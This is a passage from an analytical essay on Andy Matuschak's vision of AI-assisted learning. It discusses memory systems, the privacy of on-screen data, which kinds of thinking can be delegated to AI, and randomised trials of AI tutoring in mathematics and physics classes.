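All the participants had chosen to read about quantum computing, and the long-term figures come from those who kept returning. In *Quantum Country readers reliably develop detailed retention for embedded questions*, Matuschak asks whether such readers would have remembered the material anyway, or knew it already. The authors also ran and analysed the experiments themselves. It is uncertain how far the results extend to other subjects, since readers of several non-technical essays in the same format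 had much lower accuracy. At least 70 per cent of readers failed the worst questions in those essays, compared with about half for Quantum Country's worst, according to Matuschak's *It's particularly difficult to write consistently-remembered prompts for non-technical mnemonic texts*. Signal processing is a technical subject, so the results may be more likely to apply to Sam.

The bigger gap is between recalling an answer and using it. Matuschak writes in *Recall rates are a misleading proxy for more meaningful goals* that the real aim is to help people do things they care about, and that nobody yet knows whether maximizing recall achieves that. He and Nielsen can offer only anecdotes. One reader expected to get lost ten minutes into a technical seminar on quantum computing but followed it for 40 or 45. Sam has to choose a filter for unfamiliar data, and no one has tested Quantum Country's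 readers on a task like that.

### Faults in memory systems

Matuschak maintains thousands of questions in his own memory system with about ten minutes of review a day, but he acknowledges several problems with it. After a few reviews he recognises the wording of a question and produces the answer without thinking, so he suspects he would fail to recall it from a different cue. The questions are fairly abstract, and when he meets a real problem he doesn't always see which knowledge applies. They also stay the same for years, when ideally they would deepen his understanding. Unless he takes care, they feel like generic textbook questions with little connection to his project.

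Sam's changing, project-based questions are meant to solve these problems. *A primitive for enabling environments* (Matuschak, 2024) explains why ordinary flashcards can't. Applying knowledge in a new situation involves surprise, and people can't surprise themselves with questions they wrote. Matuschak proposes that the system instead store a highlighted passage, its context and perhaps a comment on why it mattered to the reader, and generate new tasks from these over time. This also lets readers decide what to practise. He had learned from his work on texts like Quantum Country that motivated adults rarely want to study whatever an author selects.

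The models of late 2024 could not yet do this well. Matuschak and his collaborator Ozzie Kirkby found that the models could reword a good question fairly reliably, which deals with the first fault. But the models usually wrote poor new questions about anything beyond simple facts, and they were bad at guessing what a reader had wanted from a highlight. The two men therefore trained a classifier, a program that scores questions, on a set that grew to more than two thousand examples. It worked on texts it had seen in training and much less well on others. Kirkby and Matuschak write in *Can LLMs create lasting flashcards from readers' highlights?* that they still aim to make memory as effortless as using a highlighter.

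The evidence from Quantum Country doesn't automatically carry over to questions written by AI, even though models have improved a great deal since 2024. Matuschak and Nielsen wrote its questions by hand, with great care. They had worried that readers would lose something by not writing their own, since writing a question is itself an act of understanding, but they guessed that expert quality made up for the loss. If Sam's AI writes mediocre questions, Sam gets neither the understanding that comes from writing them nor the benefit of expert quality.

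### Access to everything on Sam's computer

The AI can fit its help to Sam partly because it can learn from all the text that has ever appeared on Sam's screen and everything Sam has done on the computer. Matuschak's brief answer to the privacy objection is that the AI does this "with permission and executing locally". Local processing is a serious protection because no company needs to receive the record, but anyone who steals the laptop or breaks into it would find that record in one place. Local processing also restricts the design to models small enough for a personal computer, while the strongest models run in data centres.

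Permission is harder, because much of what appears on Sam's screen concerns other people. Sam's employer may not want an outside AI reading its code, and friends who write to Sam haven't agreed to let an AI read their messages. Matuschak mentions permission for the recording at the coffee meeting, but he doesn't discuss the employer or the friends.

Most of the story would work if the AI had much less access. It needs the code, the paper and the dataset's documentation to explain "axis=1", and little more than the dataset to make the live figure. It needs to know about the project and roughly what Sam has studied to mark a route through the textbook, and Sam could type that in a couple of minutes. Only the search for a first project draws on years of documents and browsing. A cautious version could read one project folder and ask Sam about everything else. But Sam would then have to describe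 their own interests and gaps, which novices often do badly, and this is one of the things that limited chatbot tutors.

### What makes Sam stop to study

In the story, Sam turns to the textbook because the short answers about filters no longer feel like enough. The design depends on that feeling, which is least reliable when the material is new and hard, as it is for Sam. Sam could accept every changeset, watch the code run and never open the book.

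Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 measurements per second and Sam's code keeps every tenth one. The remaining 100 measurements per second are below the Nyquist rate for a rhythm of 70 cycles per second in the signal, so that rhythm shows up in the data as one of 30 cycles per second that was never in the brain. The program raises no error, and the graph looks fine. The usual remedy is to filter out the fast rhythms before downsampling, but someone who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to ask about it.

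Quantum Country has a partial remedy. Matuschak told Patel that its questions did more than help people remember. Readers sometimes met an important word in a question and realised they hadn't noticed it in the text, and some then slowed down and read more carefully. Sam's AI asks such questions too, but in the textbook and the widget, after Sam has already decided to study. A question just before Sam inserts the downsampling code would catch the error sooner. It would also interrupt someone who wants to get on with the project, and a compulsory question would start to resemble the tutor that Matuschak rejects.

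Matuschak expects the learner's own aims to provide most of the pressure to understand, and sometimes they will. If Sam wants to join the field, a scientist at the meetup may ask why the analysis shows a rhythm at 30 cycles per second, and people who use the published package may report strange results. These checks come late, but from people whose opinion Sam cares about. If Sam mainly wants the package to exist, that aim gives little reason to understand it. Coding agents have made this case more common since the talk. Matuschak's own writing extensions are an example, and his choice was sensible because he had no need to learn how they worked.

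Strong motivation doesn't guarantee careful thought either. In March 2026, Matuschak admitted that he and his collaborators had all caught themselves "volleying with agents as a way to avoid thinking carefully about a problem". They are experienced people working on projects they chose, much like Sam.

Sam could deal with this in advance by telling the AI to hold back any code that alters the signal until Sam has predicted its effect. The demonstration has no such setting, but it would fit Matuschak's principles because the rule would be Sam's own. It would also resemble the Beeminder penalty he set up for himself.

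## Which parts of thinking and knowing can be handed to AI

A rule like Sam's depends on a view of what people should still understand when software can do the work for them. Matuschak has never set out such a view in full, but in his writings and interviews he is more open to some kinds of delegation than others. He gladly accepts help with metacognition, provided he relies on it less as he improves. He won't let anyone else choose what he pursues. He doubts that people can hand over knowledge itself without losing something important, though he is much less sure what they would lose.

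### Planning and choosing

Matuschak told Patel that beginners have to rely on someone else's judgment of what they need to know. People who want to build an image generator, for example, don't know which parts of machine learning it requires, so they pick up a textbook and trust its author. Quantum Country's questions help readers with another part of metacognition, noticing what they have missed.

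Patel objected that learners who ask whether they need the next chapter are doing the planning that the syllabus was supposed to spare them. Matuschak agreed and advised treating the plan as tentative and revising it along the way. Planning means guessing the steps between what people know and what they want to know, which is feasible when the gap is small and very hard when it is large. So learners can take over more of the planning as the gap narrows.

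An AI could plan a learner's study more precisely than a borrowed syllabus, but a syllabus ends after a term, while a chatbot will keep answering "what should I do next?" for years. Unless its designers make it gradually withdraw this help, the learner has to decide to stop asking.

Handing over the choice of aims is more serious. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Matuschak wrote that the Primer manipulates Nell so completely that it is hard to tell whether she has any meaningful goals beyond those its makers thought good for her. A learner with a bad syllabus can still notice that it isn't leading where they want to go, but Nell can't check the Primer this way because her aims also came from it.

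### Limits that better reasoning won't remove

Matuschak's working note *What kinds of learning will be valuable in a world with powerful AI?*, last updated on 24 November 2025, is about the loss of knowledge itself. He had already worked out much of the argument in his March 2024 essay on what is worth learning, but when he spoke about morality that May, he put imposed agendas first.

In his note, Matuschak assumes an AI that scores at least 90 per cent on both GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, and MMMU, a test that mixes text with images. By November 2025, the best scores he listed were 92 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 81 per cent on MMMU. People with doctorates get about 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond questions in their own field, and the median expert gets 83 per cent on MMMU.

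Matuschak thinks forecasts of what models will be able to do in three years quickly turn into guesswork, so he looks for limits that don't come from a model's reasoning ability. As an example of a limit that does, he describes asking GPT-4 in early 2024 to translate a fairly complex algorithm from JavaScript into Python. The translation had serious bugs because the two languages handle numbers differently. (JavaScript's ordinary numbers, for instance, stop being exact for whole numbers above about nine quadrillion, while Python's integers stay exact.) He needed to know both languages to find the mistake. GPT-4 kept repeating it after he explained it, so he wrote the fix himself.

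But the model already had all the information it needed, and the right answer didn't depend on anything about him. Matuschak concluded that at some point, "maybe next year, maybe in the distant future", he would no longer need that knowledge to supervise a translation. Two years later he was using coding agents to build complex extensions without supervising their code, so in this case the method correctly predicted the direction of change.

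A composer writing a cello concerto would find it hard to describe the music to an AI, and also doesn't yet know what the piece should be. They find out by trying themes and comparing how each one sounds with what they had imagined. Matuschak takes this idea from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they act. Matuschak believes software design, urban planning and public policy work in much the same way, because people discover what they want partly by attempting it.

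### What he expects people to keep learning

Matuschak thinks people will need taste to guide such work. He means a stock of ideas and techniques in a field, a sense of what each would do to the work, and the ability to see and judge the result. In medicine or business, people might call this professional judgment. Concepts help to build taste. A cook may follow several recipes without realising that they all use braising. After studying braising, the cook can decide on a cold evening to braise the fennel that a recipe says to steam.

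Taste also depends on some technical knowledge. Several digital currencies before Bitcoin had failed for technical reasons, and nobody could have wanted to build something like Bitcoin without understanding those reasons. People also learn what a technique does by using it repeatedly, and Matuschak asks how anyone would learn this if an AI solved every problem from start to finish. He expects people to need less of the knowledge that matters only in well-defined subtasks, such as the quadratic formula or the syntax of a programming language. He has some doubt even about this, because he sometimes notices a new opportunity while doing quite mechanical design work.

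Other items on his list don't depend on steering an AI. People will still want to dance, play the cello and solve crosswords, because the pleasure is in doing these things. Some knowledge, such as what a hypercube looks like, is enjoyable for its own sake. Each person must answer questions in moral philosophy for themselves. He also lists knowing how to work with others and noticing one's own bodily reactions, such as a gut feeling about a proposal, which an AI can't perceive.

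Some of these limits are firmer than others. However much AI improves, it cannot enjoy playing the cello on somebody's behalf. The limit on handing over ill-defined work is less firm, as Matuschak concedes when he asks whether a powerful enough AI could learn his taste. He thinks AI could in principle match a doctor's diagnosis, which is fairly objective, but probably not a concerto meant to express someone's inner life. He places architecture somewhere in between.

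Even if a person must take part, they may not need to know a lot. People who commission a house often discover what they want by reacting to one set of drawings after another, without learning architecture. Matuschak replies that "I like this" and "I don't like that" give too little direction when there are so many possible results. But a good architect asks questions that turn a client's vague reactions into decisions, and an AI might learn to do the same. Matuschak's argument works best for people who want to do the design work themselves.

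### The argument from autonomy

Matuschak then asks what people would lose if they outsourced all knowing to AI. He draws on Neil Postman's *Technopoly* and Ivan Illich's *Tools for Conviviality*, two critiques of how technology can come to govern the people who use it. He puts several of the steps as questions, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who understand their tools can shape their surroundings and their society according to their own values. People who don't mostly have to adapt to them.
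2. Nobody can develop judgment or a critical sense without knowing anything.
3. If all knowledge were in systems that people couldn't see into, they would lose both their influence and their judgment.
4. A small reserve of knowledge, such as the Great Books, would not prevent this, because people would still have given up control of technical matters, where more and more of the power lies.

He concludes that autonomy and freedom would be particularly at risk. He presumes the social fabric would suffer too, but finds it hard to predict how.

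The second step has better support than Matuschak claims. Elsewhere in the note he describes evidence that what people know affects what they notice. People recognise a letter more easily in a real word than in a nonsense string. The psychologist Gary Klein found that intelligence officers noticed very different things in their data depending on how they framed the situation, and that experts did better largely because they had more frames. Matuschak says this evidence doesn't help him much to work out how the value of knowledge will shift. But it does suggest why someone who knows nothing about a subject would make a poor critic of an AI's answers, since they wouldn't notice what was odd about them.

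Matuschak's own practice counts against the first step. He has reshaped his writing software more freely since agents began writing the code, even though he doesn't supervise it. But he understands how the editor combines extensions, which he explained in the March 2026 talk, and he knows exactly what he wants from his notes. So people may need to understand a tool only at the level where they make choices about it. That level will vary, and somebody should understand much more about a voting machine or a power grid.

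Matuschak himself raises another difficulty. People have always relied on others for much of their knowledge, though consulting them takes effort or money. He wonders whether AI is like that "but with somewhat altered characteristics", but doesn't answer the question. Almost everyone already depends on doctors, electricians and water engineers whose work they couldn't check, and few would say this has made them less autonomous. If the argument implied that people must understand every tool they use, it would also rule out this ordinary dependence on experts.

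It has more force when applied to a whole society. Experts disagree in public, belong to different institutions and can lose their licences. A patient who distrusts one doctor can ask another. If doctors also relied on AI for everything they knew, the second opinion might come from the same model as the first, and no human could tell whether it was wrong. In his 2024 essay, Matuschak added that when few people understand the systems that everyone depends on, a technical elite can accumulate power. In one respect AI makes this less likely, because anyone can ask it to explain a power grid, and few engineers have time to do that.

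The argument is therefore a good reason to keep enough people in every important field who know it for themselves, and a weaker reason for any particular learner to study signal processing. But each learner may sensibly decide to leave a subject to the machines, and if nearly all do, the field will have almost no one left who could object.

### Knowledge that nobody has put into words

Following Schön, Matuschak observes that people in complex situations often have a vague feel for what to try, and act on it before they can explain it. If working with AI requires explicit communication, he reasons, people can't use it in such a situation until they understand the situation well.

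Designers no longer always have to explain an idea before an AI can help them develop it. An AI with access to the screen can see which drafts a designer keeps, what they delete and where they hesitate, then offer three variants to choose from. Matuschak reported something similar at MIT on 3 March 2026, apparently his latest dated public statement on AI, though his homepage lists newer, undated essays. He had spent 2025 working with two designers who could program only slowly. At the start of the year, prototypes built by AI agents fell apart after a couple of revisions. By the end, the designers could use the agents to develop new interface ideas for weeks at a time, including ideas that "aren't yet coherent". Before that, they had to explain an idea to Matuschak and persuade him to build a prototype, and in a couple of cases he didn't understand the idea until he saw it working.

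Part of his point still holds. Seeing someone delete a paragraph doesn't tell an AI whether it was false or dull, or whether the writer is saving it for later. Someone still has to have the vague feeling and recognise when a prototype matches it. Both designers also began their careers in design and spent their formative years in the arts, so their success doesn't show that a beginner could acquire the same feel by directing agents.

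Matuschak also warned in the talk about a different kind of delegation, saying that working with agents all day left his attention fragmented. He read a message from one of the designers, Nio Ono, who felt "robbed of agency" and could "scarcely recognize" their own goals. Ono had also described the same tools as liberating. One person's account is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who hand over only the execution may find it harder to keep track of their goals.

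### Understanding in order to take part

Four months later, the designer Geoffrey Litt offered a reason to understand code that doesn't depend on agents making mistakes. Willison (2026) heard him speak at a conference for AI engineers and singled out the phrase "understand to participate". In the written version, *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) contrasts this with understanding code to verify that the agent's work is correct. Verification is becoming a weaker reason to understand code because agents are getting better at checking their own work. But a project takes many rounds of work, and people need a rich set of concepts to think of what to do next. Without those concepts, they build up "cognitive debt", which they can ignore for a while but will cause them problems later.

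Litt's distinction between understanding in order to verify and understanding in order to participate fits Matuschak's method. Matuschak used his knowledge to verify when he caught GPT-4's number bug, and he expected to need that knowledge only until the models improved. He uses taste to participate. Litt's practical proposal is to have the agent explain each change it makes. His own agent writes an explanation that starts with the background, gives the intuition before the code and sometimes includes an interactive figure. In one example, he drags rocks around a video game's garden to see how its perspective works. Litt says he uses the explanations every day, and he also uses quizzes to check his understanding. This is similar to the help that Sam gets.

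Litt works at Notion, which sells software for sharing such documents, and his account is based on experience rather than a test. An agent could also propose the next idea, perhaps a better one than people would. People would then need to understand the project mainly because they wanted it to remain theirs.

### Trials of learning with AI

Students can do very well while learning with AI and then badly without it. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, roughly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics either without AI or with one of two tools built on GPT-4. GPT Base gave them largely unrestricted access to the model, while GPT Tutor gave hints designed by teachers. During practice, GPT Base raised performance by 48 per cent, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), and GPT Tutor raised it by 127 per cent, according to Hardman, in *From AI Tutors to AI Study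 Mates*. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base students did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without it. GPT Tutor's safeguards reduced this harm but produced no clear gain, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026).

Kestin and colleagues had a better result with undergraduate physics at Harvard. In their crossover trial, in which each student experienced both methods, a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than an active-learning class. The comparison doesn't show how long the gains lasted. Kumar and colleagues' study of about 1,200 adults provides less evidence about reliance, because participants read explanations that GPT-4 had written in advance and couldn't ask it to do the work.

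Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested a chatbot with no special safeguards. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. In half the laboratory sessions, students could use ChatGPT running GPT-4o. On a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, though a difference that size could be chance (p = 0.068). Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, but nobody broke the rules in the second session a week later.

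Students who mostly asked the AI to explain things kept an advantage a week later, while those who had it write for them did not. Only 9 per cent of the AI users were in the group that had it write for them. The students also chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the strongest trial published that year, which ran in Sierra Leone from October to December 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 students, to ordinary lessons or to lessons that used Gemini's Guided Learning half the time. In the Gemini lessons, students worked in pairs, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the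 60th percentile. Students who were already stronger gained more. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. Teachers also introduced each lesson, planned the prompts and led a discussion afterwards, so the gain cannot be credited to Gemini alone.

Structure also mattered when Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues added AI to an existing mathematics platform for more than 6,000 American middle-school students (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). A week later, results were most encouraging when students had to master one exercise before moving on, but these results were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies.

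So AI can weaken what people can do alone, particularly when it gives them the answers, but it doesn't have to. None of these trials tests Matuschak's design, since researchers or teachers chose the subject and no one was pursuing a long project of their own. The trials also lasted weeks at most, which is too short to show whether a society loses its judgment.

Two experiments with working adults, which Contractor and Reyes summarise, come closer to Sam's situation. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it. After Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant and then took it away, the senior lawyers worked better than before, but the junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers could recognise what was good in a draft. Matuschak fears that beginners will never acquire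 this kind of taste if an AI does all their work.
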